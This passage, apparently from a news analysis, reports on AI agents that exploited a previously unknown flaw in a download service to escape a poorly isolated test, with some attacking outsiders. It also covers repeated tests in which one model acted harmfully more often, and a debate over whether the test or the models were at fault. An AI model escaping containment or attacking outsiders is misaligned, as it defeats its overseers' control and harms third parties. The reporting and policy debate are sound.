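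Others were alarmed by the abilities of the models themselves, which had found a previously unknown flaw in the download service and used it to get out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. According to Patria.cz, Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that the company's own agents had produced similar results without using the latest models.

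A badly isolated test explains how the agents got out, but not why some of them attacked and others refused. When Anthropic repeated the Irregular tests that had led to its own break-ins, Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than newer models did, so the choice of model mattered as well as the test. People will keep leaving gaps in isolation, which makes an agent that attacks outsiders whenever there is a gap dangerous.

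The two explanations call for different remedies. If the test was at fault, regulators should require better isolation and monitoring. If the models were at fault, developers also need to change how they train them, and may have to delay releasing them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents could help OpenAI defend itself by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions.

Investigators need to examine both the agents' behaviour and the managers' decisions to settle this. OpenAI let METR study only the agents' behaviour, but the court case in California may reveal more about what the managers knew and when.
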